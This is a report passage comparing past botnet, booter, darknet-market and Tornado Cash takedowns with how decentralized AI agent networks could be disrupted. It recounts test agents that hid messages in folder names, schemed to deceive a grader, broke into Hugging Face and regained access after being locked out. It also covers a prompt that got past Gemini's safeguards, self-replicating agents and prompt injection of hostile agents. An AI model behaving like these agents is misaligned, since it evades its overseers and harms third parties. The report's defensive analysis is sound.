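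The FBI identified three young Americans as the authors, and they pleaded guilty. In September 2018 a judge gave each of them five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service. The sentences were light because the three had helped investigators identify other suspects and had helped companies deal with attacks. An arrest may also lead people who know how a network works to help the police.

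By the time the FBI found Mirai's authors, however, other people were already running their own Mirai botnets without the authors' help. The FBI couldn't withdraw the code, and programmers have kept adapting it since. Security researchers consider Aisuru, one of the botnets that US authorities disrupted in March 2026, a descendant of Mirai. Levashov, by contrast, kept the program for Kelihos to himself, so his arrest removed the person most able to rebuild it.

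### Arrests, seizures and warnings compared

The best comparative evidence concerns booters, websites selling attacks that flood a target with traffic. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and many customers are teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game.

Many booters use reflection. They send small requests to badly configured servers and forge the return address, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers can count these attacks by running decoy versions of these servers, which record the victim's address but don't take part in the attack. Collier and colleagues also collected the running totals that booters display on their own websites.

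Their model assumes that the expected number of attacks in a week is

A × S × e^(0.01t + b),

where A is the starting level, S adjusts for the season, t is the number of weeks since June 2016, and b is the effect of a police action or similar event while it lasts (otherwise zero). The 0.01 means that attacks were growing by about 1% a week. For an FBI operation in December 2018, the researchers estimated b at −0.393. Since e^(−0.393) is about 0.675, attacks were about 32% below the expected level.

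The first five rows of the table come from this study. The last two come from *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), which measured a later series of seizures.

| Date | Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | HackForums closed its section for booters | −30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017 | A British court sentenced a 19-year-old over the booter vDOS | −24% | 3 weeks |
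| April 2018 | Police seized the booter Webstresser and arrested its alleged administrators | −21% | 3 weeks |
| October 2018 | A US court sentenced one of Mirai's authors for a second time | −40% | 8 weeks |
| December 2018 | The FBI seized 15 domains and announced three arrests | −32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022 | The FBI seized 49 domains; US and British authorities charged or arrested seven people | −20% to −40% | At most about 6 weeks |
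| May 2023 | US authorities seized 13 more domains | No clear change | – |

The longest drop followed the closure of the booter section on HackForums, a discussion forum. The forum's owner closed it after a phone call with an FBI agent, without any seizure. Buyers lost the main place where they found and compared booters. But the Dyn attack happened the same month, and police in many countries arrested 34 booter users that December, so the closure may not explain the whole drop.

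An advertising campaign may have been the most cost-effective measure. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts that warned people searching for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had grown throughout 2017 but stopped growing while the adverts ran, whereas attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Vu and colleagues put the campaign's cost at only a few thousand pounds.

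The comparison with the United States makes this fairly convincing, but it assumes that British booter users mostly attack people in Britain. The vDOS sentence, passed in a British court just before the campaign, may also have discouraged some users. Later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI took about half of all working booters offline. Of the 48 it targeted, 25 came back under new domain names, half of them within 19 hours, and the other 23 never returned. Two of their operators openly gave up and offered their domains and code for sale or looked for freelance work. One said on Telegram that his income was risky and that he expected more police action. The threat of arrest seems to have been enough to make some operators quit.

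The operators who remained were harder to discourage. In May 2023 US authorities seized the domains of 11 booters, nine of which had already lost domains to them, and all 11 came back. Some operators had kept spare domains, which was already a known tactic. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes a booter that lost its domain in the 2018 operation and was attracting visitors at another within three days. Its operator had registered the second domain six months earlier, and customers' old passwords still worked.

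The booters that came back after the first wave had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before, but attacks returned to their old level within about six weeks. The two largest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, had survived both waves, and new ones had opened. An operator can therefore lose most of their business while the total number of attacks hardly changes.

### What the attack counts can show

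Attack counts are better evidence than police announcements, but they may exaggerate the effect of police action. Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell well below the trend and then matched them to events in the news, which makes chance matches more likely. They found no significant drop after a British court in April 2017 sentenced the operator of another booter, Titaniumstresser, to two years' detention.

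The drop in attacks after the second Mirai sentence lasted eight weeks, until almost exactly the day of the FBI's operation in December 2018. Attacks therefore seem to have been below trend for about 18 weeks in a row, which also makes it hard to say how much of the later part was due to the FBI. It would be odd for the sentence to have caused the largest drop in the table, since the defendant got six months' home confinement and a large restitution order, not prison. Collier and colleagues conclude that well-publicized court cases have no consistent effect.

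Using four sources, Vu and colleagues estimated that the 2022 seizures were followed by drops of about 13% in the booters' own totals, 16% in reflection-type attacks reported by a security company's customers, and 39% and 43% in attacks recorded by two sets of decoys. But attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. At Christmas 2021, with no comparable operation, one set of decoys recorded a 37% drop and the security company an 18% drop, about the same as a year later. The other two sources showed no significant drop in 2021, so the seizures probably had some effect, but the researchers treat their estimates as an upper limit.

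The decoys also miss attacks that don't use reflection. After the 2018 operation, the attacks they recorded levelled off, but the totals on booters' websites started growing again in March 2019. Collier and colleagues think booters were switching to botnets that send traffic directly. The police may therefore have changed how booters attacked more than how often.

None of these counts can isolate the effect of an arrest, because the large operations combined arrests with seizures. Collier and colleagues leave open whether arrests are essential, but point out that an arrest should at least prevent the same person from reopening the next day. In a talk on this research, they recommended targeting the people who manage booters' servers, because their work is tedious and has little status. People may be easier to scare away from such work than from work they are proud of.

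### Ross Ulbricht's life sentence

In May 2015 a US judge sentenced Ross Ulbricht, who had run Silk Road, to life in prison without parole. She said she wanted to deter others from following him.

Isak Ladegaard studied darknet drug sales during this period and found no sign that the publicity had discouraged trade. According to Collier and colleagues' summary of his 2018 study, high-profile sentences appeared to increase the markets' revenue.

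The sentence may have advertised the markets to people who hadn't heard of them, as press coverage of Silk Road's closure possibly did in 2013. But Evolution's administrators had disappeared with their users' money two months before the sentence, and many buyers were moving to other markets. This makes it hard to attribute a change in sales to the sentence, so the study is stronger evidence that the sentence didn't reduce trade than that it increased it.

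This is consistent with other research on crime, which generally finds that people respond more to how likely they are to get caught than to how severe the punishment is. Ordinary sellers, who weren't running a market, could also learn little about their own risk from the sentence. It may have discouraged a few people from starting a market, but total sales wouldn't reveal that as long as enough others were willing to start one.

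Ulbricht had spent more than 11 years in custody when President Trump gave him a full pardon on 21 January 2025. Would-be administrators could hardly count on the same treatment, since Ulbricht had years of public campaigning and a promise from a presidential candidate behind him. But they could still take his pardon as a sign that even a life sentence may be temporary.

### Tornado Cash after its developers gave up control

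Police can make an arrested operator shut down his servers, but the developers of Tornado Cash had no way to shut down its central program.

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides the connection between the sender and the receiver of a cryptocurrency payment. It runs on smart contracts, programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain that anyone can use by sending them a transaction. A user deposits a standard amount, such as 1 or 100 units of Ethereum's currency, together with a scrambled version of a secret number. To withdraw the same amount to a new account later, the user supplies a mathematical proof that he knows the secret behind one of the deposits, but the proof doesn't reveal which one. The contract records a code derived from the secret so that nobody can withdraw the same deposit twice. Observers can see all the deposits and withdrawals, but they can't match them if enough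 people use the service.

In May 2020 the developers gave up the power to change the main contracts. Since then, nobody has been able to alter them or switch them off, and every full copy of the blockchain contains them.

The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, making it illegal for Americans to use. The authorities said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. That seems close to the total that had ever passed through the service. Elliptic estimated the criminal part at about $1.5 billion, some of it stolen by North Korean hackers.

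The sanctions worked through companies that helped people use the contracts. The website most people used went offline, GitHub removed the code, and companies that connect users to Ethereum blocked requests to the contracts. Chainalysis found that deposits fell by 68% in the following 30 days. For a time, most new blocks on Ethereum came through intermediaries that left out Tornado Cash transactions. Others still accepted them, so payments took longer but could still go through. Activity partly recovered while the sanctions were still in force.

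Six users sued the Treasury, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in their favour in November 2024. The sanctions law lets the government block the property of foreign persons and organizations, but the judges held that the unchangeable contracts aren't property, because nobody can own them, control them or exclude others from using them. They acknowledged the danger of criminal use but said it was up to Congress to update the law. The ruling didn't protect contracts that somebody can still change. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

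### Liability for publishing code

Governments also prosecuted the developers of Tornado Cash. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev in August 2022, and in May 2024 a court sentenced him to 64 months in prison for money laundering. The judge called Tornado Cash "a tool intended for criminals". Pertsev appealed and left prison in February 2025 under electronic monitoring. The United States charged two other founders, Roman Semenov and Roman Storm, in August 2023. Semenov remained at large, and Storm went on trial in New York in 2025.

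That August, a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. It couldn't agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions. Prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on those two charges, and Storm asked the judge to acquit him on all counts. The judge heard both sides on 9 April 2026 but didn't rule, and said she hadn't made up her mind.

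Storm's lawyers say he published lawful software and didn't control what others did with it. Tornado Cash has ordinary uses. For example, someone who pays a shop from a public blockchain account may not want the shop to see his savings. The Treasury itself told Congress in 2026 that mixers can serve such purposes, as Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet* reports. The defence argues that knowing about misuse doesn't prove criminal intent, and that a conviction would violate free speech by making it a crime to publish decentralized software. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* quotes a lawyer at a cryptocurrency lobby group who worries that lawful work could become criminal once enough criminals use the result, with no clear threshold for how many is enough.

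Prosecutors say Storm did more than publish code. They say he deployed and updated the service and collected millions in fees while he knew that sanctioned hackers were using it. When questioned by the judge, a prosecutor said that merely creating Tornado Cash was not a crime but suggested that maintaining it could be.

The prosecution has the stronger argument about the parts that Storm and his partners still controlled, such as the website. In 2022 they made it reject accounts on the US sanctions list, so they could evidently have changed it further. The defence can reply that the block did little good, because anyone could use the contracts without the website. As in *Grokster*, much depends on what the developers intended, but in that case the Supreme Court had evidence that the companies had promoted illegal copying. Continuing to earn money from a service while knowing that criminals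 use it is less clear evidence of intent.

The US government hasn't been consistent either. After the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without bad intent isn't a crime, and that the department would no longer approve new charges over truly decentralized services that only automate transactions between users. Prosecutors in New York still continued with Storm's case.

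The appeal ruling and the prosecution give cautious developers a reason to publish a finished program that nobody can switch off, and then have nothing more to do with it. The contracts escaped sanctions because nobody could control them, while the case against Storm relies heavily on what he continued to operate and maintain. Abandoning the program this way would reduce the developers' legal risk, but if criminals later used it, arresting the developers wouldn't stop it.

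## How AI agent networks without a hub are built and what they have done

Tornado Cash's contracts can stay on Ethereum with nobody maintaining them because they need very little computing. An AI agent needs a language model for every step it takes, so somebody has to keep supplying powerful hardware. The agent also needs storage for what it learns, a way to find other agents and a way to pay its bills, and a different person or company may control each one.

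### What an agent needs to keep running

An ordinary program sends the agent's language model the task and the results so far, then carries out the action the model outputs. In a self-hosted agent, this program runs on a computer that the user controls, but the model usually runs on a company's servers, partly because the best models aren't available for download.

The program also stores the agent's memory, often as plain text files, along with its passwords and any cryptocurrency keys. Whoever controls the computer can normally read or delete this data. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, is meant to prevent even the machine's owner from seeing or changing what runs inside. Hu and Fangting (2026) explain in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that an agent can generate its own keys there, and the person who launched it can't extract them. But the machine's owner can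 still switch the agent off.

An agent can reduce that risk by renting hardware through a decentralized computing network, where many independent owners offer their machines for cryptocurrency. If one owner disconnects the agent, a copy can start on another machine, as long as the agent's memory and keys are also stored elsewhere.

Agents can find each other through a website, a shared server or a public directory on a blockchain. In 2025, Ethereum developers proposed ERC-8004, a standard for such a directory. It gives each agent an identity and a reputation record that the agent can use across services. An owner could register a thousand agents and have them give each other good reviews, much as sellers on OpenBazaar could review their own goods.

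Payment is difficult for an agent because banks require customers to identify themselves. A cryptocurrency wallet requires only a key, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists companies that already accept cryptocurrency for computing or for access to language models. Having no money or identity hindered an agent in an incident at the AI company Anthropic. During a security test, the agent, which ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, tried to publish a software package on the real internet. According to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), it needed an email address, which required a phone number, and it failed to get the money for one. It then found a free email provider and published the package.

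| Need | Usual arrangement | Who can stop it | More independent arrangement | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | A company hosts it | The company | An open-weight model on rented machines | The owner of each machine |
| Keeping memory and keys | Files on the user's computer | The user | A trusted execution environment, with copies elsewhere | The owner of each machine, by switching it off |
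| Finding other agents | A website or shared server | Its operator | A blockchain directory | Nobody can delete the record, but companies that answer queries can refuse |
| Paying | The user's bank card | The user or the bank | The agent's own wallet | Nobody can close the wallet, but sellers can refuse its money |

Each of the more independent arrangements exists in some form, but few people combine them. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the field, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI and cryptocurrency technology are still in the "very early stages" of meaningful integration. They also want better evidence that decentralized computing can compete with ordinary cloud companies on cost.

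### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The best-known self-hosted agent is OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025. People install it on their own computers and give it instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It can read their email, use a browser and run commands. Qu and colleagues note that some users have tried to use it to make money through trading or freelance work.

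Nobody can switch off every copy of OpenClaw at once, since the copies run on their users' machines and the code is public. But many copies rely on the same few model companies. If one of these companies refuses to serve a user, the user has to switch to another company or to an open-weight model.

In January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site where agents could post and people were only supposed to read. It soon claimed more than 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz then found that the site's database was open to anyone and listed only about 17,000 human owners. Outsiders could have taken over the agents' accounts and posted in their names, so it is hard to know how much of the conversation came from agents acting on their own.

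Moltbook was a hub. Its website held the accounts and posts, and its joining instructions told agents to return every few hours and follow whatever was in the site's instruction file. Bots fetch orders from a command server in much the same way. Anyone who controlled the file could have tried to direct many agents, though an agent's model or owner might have refused. Closing the site would have removed the agents' meeting place but left them running. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026.

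### Agents that pay their own way

Spore.fun, launched in 2024, is an experiment in making agents support themselves. Its agents run in trusted execution environments and have their own wallets and social media accounts. They create and promote cryptocurrency tokens to cover their costs, and successful agents produce new ones. Hu and Fangting cite a study of the project that found that agents died out under market pressure and that descendants developed in different directions.

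Hu and Fangting point out that such an agent can go bankrupt but can't die in the usual sense. It stops when its wallet is empty, and anyone can revive it by sending it money, even decades later. The blockchain preserves the wallet but doesn't run the model, so revival also requires that somebody has kept a working copy of the agent and that a suitable machine is available.

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that can get and spend the resources it needs to keep going, and can plan and act, without ongoing human participation. They describe four levels:

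- At level 1, a person pays for the agent and can stop it by ending the program or cancelling its passwords.
- At level 2, the agent earns enough to cover its costs but still depends on one host.
- At level 3, it can start copies of itself with other hosts.
- At level 4, it can also change its own methods and code when conditions change.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, partly because it is hard for an agent to earn enough to cover its own costs. They argue that one is possible in the near term because the components already exist. An ordinary OpenClaw agent is at level 1. Spore.fun's agents have some features of levels 2 and 3, but Qu and colleagues consider most projects of this kind fragile because they depend on a single source of income, usually selling speculative tokens.

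To reach level 2, an agent's expected income must at least cover its costs, including the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention a developer who reported on LinkedIn that his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a cheap model that costs roughly $1 an hour to run. Running that model around the clock would cost about $168 a week, leaving about $32 of the $200 for everything else.

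In a 2025 test that Qu and colleagues cite, agents completed only 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects. Newer models would probably do better, but an agent also has to find customers and get paid.

At level 3, the condition for survival is

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

which means that new copies have to start faster than other people remove old ones. Money limits the left side. Suppose each copy has $32 a week to spare and needs $64 to start another. It can then produce one every two weeks, so the population grows only if copies survive for more than two weeks on average.

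The formula works best if people find and remove copies one at a time. If all the copies buy access to a model from the same company, it may be able to cut them all off on the same day, however fast they were multiplying. Copies can also share a wallet, which lets the developer stop them by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets, or wallets that pay the developer a share of the profits, to appear before fully independent ones because they are more profitable for developers.

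Researchers at Fudan University reported in 2024 that agents using open-weight models had launched working copies of themselves in laboratory tests. Doing this in a laboratory is easier than finding and paying for a new host.

### The message board in OpenAI's tests

The largest known case of agents organizing themselves took place inside OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well two models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag.

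OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in an isolated environment without direct internet access. But many could reach the same server, which ran a program called Artifactory and supplied software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes how about 1,200 agents used this server as a message board.

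Agents could create folders on the server and see the names of each other's folders, so they wrote messages in the folder names. They began each message with "zz" so that it would appear at the top, because the standard tool listed folders in reverse alphabetical order. To share a file, an agent split it into hundreds or thousands of pieces and gave each piece its own folder. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

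Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they assumed that a grader would read the records of their actions and reject flags calculated this way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

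Nobody had told the agents to work together on the test, though OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents in some settings. One agent with a large computing budget sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active. Others took risks for the group, such as shutting down the program they were supposed to break into, to see whether the system would replace it with an easier version.

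The board could not check who had written a message. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. METR counted at least 19 agents with public keys and 429 signed messages. The signatures showed that the same key had signed several messages, but did not prove who had first posted the key. Botnet operators avoid this problem for their own orders by building their public key into the malware.

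### The attack on Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and posted them on the board. The next day, another discovery let agents read files on Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they could run their own commands there. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of the system's workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

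OpenAI and METR explain the agents' motive slightly differently. OpenAI emphasizes that the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, because many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible.

The agents controlled the workers through a dead drop, a public Hugging Face dataset. A script on each worker checked the dataset every five seconds, carried out any new commands and uploaded the results. IST cites Hugging Face's reconstruction, in which Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face also found that the agents used public text-sharing and file-sharing sites to pass information.

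### Who could stop the agents

OpenAI could stop all of these agents because they ran on computers it controlled, while Hugging Face could only remove them from its own systems. The sequence of events shows that OpenAI could have stopped them well before it did.

| Date | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected suspicious activity in an earlier test | Staff on call advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary |
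| 5–6 July | OpenAI took the package server offline and replaced it | The old messages disappeared, but agents had set up new boards by 8 July |
| 12 July | Many agents stopped at the same moment, for unknown reasons | Activity on the board fell sharply |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents | They lost access there but not to OpenAI's systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI stopped the tests and disabled 311 repositories used for messages | The agents lost their main means of communication |
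| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model | The model could no longer run any agents |

Replacing the package server on 6 July removed one hub but gave the next agents another. METR found agents communicating on the new server by 17:00 on 8 July, about 20 hours after the first agents in its records had started. They may have learned to do this in training, which deleting the old messages could not undo. OpenAI says it trained the research model while agents were already using improvised message boards, and that the training sometimes rewarded this behaviour.

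On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found an Artifactory signing key and some code that earlier agents had left in the server's storage. They used these to regain administrator access six days after Hugging Face had locked the earlier agents out. Anyone shutting down such a network has to deal with its stored files as well as its running agents.

The stop on 12 July can't show whether the network depended on its leaders, because it removed many ordinary participants along with all 11 agents that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. So many agents stopped together that METR suspects an outside process ended them.

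OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of them. They found no case of it lying about the transcripts but couldn't rule this out.

The incident is good evidence that agents can find each other, divide up work and rebuild a communication channel without a human operator. It is much weaker evidence that they could survive without a hub, because the agents all used OpenAI's computers and didn't have to pay for the model or find another place to run it.

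### A botnet run by conversation

In spring 2026 a criminal used an AI agent to run a botnet's command server. *Six Minutes to Compromise*, by TrendAI, the research group of the security company Trend Micro, draws on 200 logs of his conversations with Google's Gemini between 19 March and 21 April. The botnet consisted of eight computers at a dental clinic. He wrote requests in Russian, such as asking which machines were online, and the agent sent the commands.

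On 23 March he moved the botnet to a new server because firewalls had begun blocking its connections. He told the agent to study a migration guide, and six minutes later the new server was running. But when he came back from a break, no bots had connected. The agent eventually found that Cloudflare, which relayed the traffic, was dividing it between the old server and the new one. After he shut down the old server, the agent confirmed that all the bots were back. The move took two hours and 40 minutes, much of it while he was away, and he did none of the debugging himself.

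Three text files totalling about 5 KB described the whole setup. One got around many of Gemini's safeguards by telling it that it was helping an authorized security tester. Another explained how to operate the botnet, and the third explained how to move it. The agent also used an archive of server code during the move, but TrendAI says an AI could rewrite such code within minutes. Someone with little technical knowledge could therefore copy the operation from a few pages of text.

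This botnet was as centralized as the ones police have been seizing for years. The infected computers ran a simple script that checked one server for orders every five seconds, and they had no AI or peer list of their own. The agent made the server quicker to replace. Cloudflare was sending the bots to both servers, so they were presumably using the same web address throughout. If the criminal had lost control of that address, moving quickly to another server wouldn't have helped him.

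He also depended on Google to run the model, Gemini. It refused to write a program that would spread through a network and infect as many machines as possible, and he moved on to something else. If Google had closed his account, he could have given the same three files to another company's model or an open-weight one, though he might have had to rewrite the file that got him past the safeguards.

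## Which takedown methods would work on AI agent networks

Google could have stopped the AI administrator of the dental-clinic botnet by closing one account, an option defenders never had against an ordinary botnet. But an agent that loses its operator is harder to deal with than a bot, because it still has a goal and can treat the lost connection as a problem to solve.

Past takedown methods worked because each network met a particular condition, such as depending on a server that police could reach. Nobody has publicly tried these methods on a large agent network running outside its developer's systems, so they can only be judged by whether agent networks meet the same conditions.

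### Seizing servers and refusing service

Seizing a domain or server halts a network if the members can't work without it and can't quickly replace it. Agents can replace a meeting place quickly. OpenAI's agents had new message boards about two days after losing the old ones.

Police could find a meeting place hidden by Tor, but the computer scientist Brian Levine estimates that it would cost about $80,000 to run enough Tor relays for a month to have a 90% chance of locating a particular hidden server. That might be worth paying to find a darknet market, but not to find a message board that agents can set up again for almost nothing.

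The company that runs the model is a better target. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using its coding agent to attack about 30 organizations. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) report that agents carried out 80% to 90% of the operation. Anthropic banned the group's accounts over about ten days, without needing a warrant or the attackers' names.

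Some malware has the same weakness. LAMEHUG, which Russian state-sponsored hackers used against Ukrainian targets in 2025, used a language model to generate its attack commands while it was running. If the company hosting the model had blocked the malware's requests, it would have had no new commands to run.

A company can refuse only the misuse it recognizes, and attackers have started to divide their work between companies. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention an attack on Mexican government bodies and water utilities that used both OpenAI's models and Claude, so each company could see only its own part. The researchers therefore propose an international exchange where model companies and cloud providers would pool warning signs and coordinate their responses. Even then, a banned user could open another account under a false name, so the companies would have to keep looking for new accounts.

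Agents that run on an open-weight model don't depend on a model company, but they still need hardware with enough memory to hold the model's parameters. In a common compressed format, each parameter takes up half a byte, so a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 5 GB and can run on a gaming computer. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB, which usually means a server with several expensive chips. An infected router or television box can't run either model.

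Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that governments can still intervene through the hardware. Running open-weight models on a large scale takes specialized chips, which are mostly in central clusters and cost more than most people can afford. The argument is weaker for a small network, since a few hundred agents might need only a modest number of machines. It will also weaken if small models become good enough for the work.

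A peer-to-peer network could in principle share the work of running one large model, so that no single machine's owner could stop it. Kryś and colleagues report that start-ups have trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. Those models performed worse than others of their size. Running a model this way is also slow, because each new word has to pass through every machine that holds part of the model. The delay would be a nuisance for an agent that takes thousands of steps, though not necessarily if its task isn't urgent.

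Hosting companies could also refuse suspicious customers, but most check little more than whether a customer can pay. An agent could pass that check by using a stolen account or having a person sign up for it. For now, refusing service would probably stop more agents than any other method, because most agents use hosted models. It would work less well against people who have prepared for it.

### Isolating agents from each other

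CrowdStrike could isolate Sality's bots in August 2026 because the bots found each other through peer lists and raised the reputation score of any peer that answered reliably, even a fake one. Glassworm's malware looked for orders in a limited number of places, and defenders could extract those locations from a captured copy. But an AI agent can look in places that nobody wrote into its program. If its usual contacts stop answering, it can search the web, write to an old address in its memory or leave a message on a public site.

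Two isolated agents still have to pick the same place to meet. Copies of one model have an advantage because they tend to make similar choices. Defenders could exploit this by running their own copy, giving it the same memory and watching where it looks for the others. This would be easiest with an open-weight model, which they can run as often as they like. I don't know of anyone who has tried it.

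Signed messages would make infiltration harder if agents worked only with keys that had a long record of useful contributions. Defenders would then have to help the network before they could disrupt it, as they would with a botnet that trusts only proven peers, and giving that help might be illegal.

But signatures also help defenders list the members. A key that signs every message is a more stable label than an internet address, and defenders can use it to see which agents work together. One agent can still use several keys, so the list might count it more than once. If the agents also register in a public blockchain directory, defenders can copy the whole list without joining the network. Letting agents join without lasting identities would make them harder to track, but it would also make false members easy to insert.

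Mittelsteadt and colleagues want lawful agents to carry signed identities as well, starting with those that deal with power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. Operators could then record which agent did what and trace it across several organizations. A criminal's agent could leave out the identity or steal one, but the scheme would still let defenders examine unidentified agents more closely without cutting off lawful ones.

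Even perfect isolation might not stop the activity, because an agent instructed to send fraudulent emails can do that alone. Isolation would do more damage where agents rely on each other's discoveries, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Agents may also be less uniform than bots. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that every bot in a botnet follows the same routine, so one software patch or detection rule can stop them all, whereas agents can change their methods at each step. But agents that run on the same model share some weaknesses, including a tendency to fall for the same tricks.

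### Taking over and deceiving agents

The Dutch police could run Hansa because they had its keys and could imitate its administrators. Police could take over an agent network in a similar way if they captured an account or instruction file that its agents follow. For instance, whoever controlled Moltbook's instruction file could have sent new directions to many agents, and some would probably have followed them.

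Impersonating an agent would in one respect be easier than impersonating Hansa's administrators, whose old chats Dutch officers had to study to learn how they wrote. An agent consists largely of a model, a program, some keys and its memory files. Police who seize all of these can restart the agent under their own supervision, and the other agents would be unlikely to notice a difference. If the keys are in a trusted execution environment, however, police may be able to switch the agent off but not copy it.

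Agents can also change what they do because of something they read. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, mention AIxbt, an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet. After an attacker slipped it a command, it sent away about $100,000. Defenders could use the same weakness by leaving instructions in files or on websites that hostile agents are likely to read. These instructions might tell an agent to stop or to reveal where it is running.

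This depends heavily on what the defenders know about the agent. They might need hundreds of attempts to find wording that works, and an unfamiliar agent might visit only once. If they know which open-weight model the agent uses, they can test the wording on their own copy first. Developers are also making models harder to manipulate this way, so a trick that works on one version may fail on the next. The same text could also affect a lawful agent that reads it.

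Defenders also have to find the agents. One method is a honeypot, a decoy computer that looks vulnerable and has no legitimate users. In 2024 Reworr and Volkov, of the research group Palisade, set up a decoy server containing hidden instructions that an agent would likely follow and an ordinary program would ignore. They also timed the replies, since a language model answers faster than a person. In about three months they recorded roughly eight million break-in attempts and identified only eight possible agents. Agents are much more capable now, so this count is a poor guide to how common such attacks are today.

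Honeypots can also waste an attacker's time. In one set of experiments by Singer and colleagues, autonomous attackers spent about 90% of their commands on decoys. But fixed decoys mainly delayed the attackers, and stopping them required defences that reacted to their actions. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend public funding for honeypots designed for agents, and want operators of existing honeypots to start collecting data on agents now. They argue that governments otherwise have almost no evidence of how large the problem is.

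A covert takeover would therefore be a good way to learn about a network, and might let police misdirect it for a time. It would raise the same objection as the Hansa takeover did, because police would watch, and perhaps help, while agents harmed other people.

### Removing the software

Police could remove Emotet and PlugX remotely because the malware accepted commands from servers the police had taken over. Some agents would be open to similar control through their update system. If many copies fetch updates from one developer, the developer could send a version that won't run, as LimeWire did. A user who expected this could turn updates off.

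A disabling update would also shut down lawful users' agents, because most people who install OpenClaw aren't criminals and the update would be hard to limit to those who are. BitTorrent poses the same difficulty, but disabling an agent could do more harm than interrupting a download if its owner relies on it to answer customers or run part of a business.

The company might also have to pay for the damage. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's alert, cites a 2021 case in which Porsche sent a software update to a customer's car and unintentionally caused damage. The judge found that the complaint adequately alleged the intent that US computer-crime law requires. The judge did not decide whether Porsche had broken the law, but the ruling would make a cautious software company hesitate.

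Removal should be easier if agents run on rented servers. A network of agents needs better hardware than a botnet, so it might use a few hundred machines owned by hosting companies, which have staff and records and can erase the machines. The companies would have to find every copy, including backups of the agents' memory and keys, because leftover files helped later agents at OpenAI regain access.

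An agent instructed to keep a service running might also treat a copy deleted by defenders as a fault and start another. Qakbot could not notice and respond to its uninstaller in this way.

### Arresting the person behind the agents

Peter Levashov's arrest seems to have ended Kelihos because he was the one rebuilding it after each takedown. The man behind the clinic botnet was less important technically, since the agent did the debugging, but he still chose the targets, supplied the accounts and typed the requests. Arresting him would probably have stopped that botnet, at least until someone else obtained his three text files.

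An agent that earns its own money and rents its own servers would need nobody to do these things for it. Police could still gain something by arresting its developer. Qu and colleagues expect the first profitable agents to pay some of their earnings to the people who launched them, and a developer who collects money probably has a wallet key, or at least leaves a trail of payments. A developer who releases an agent as an experiment and keeps no control over it would have nothing to hand over. The developers of Tornado Cash likewise had no control over its main contracts.

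Arresting the operators is likely to work on most of the criminal agent networks that exist today, because people run them. It would fail on networks that no person runs, which are the ones that worry researchers most.

### How much faster rebuilding could matter

Many botnets took weeks or months to return after a takedown, and during that time they did less harm. If a network runs for U days between takedowns and takes R days to rebuild, the share of time it is down is

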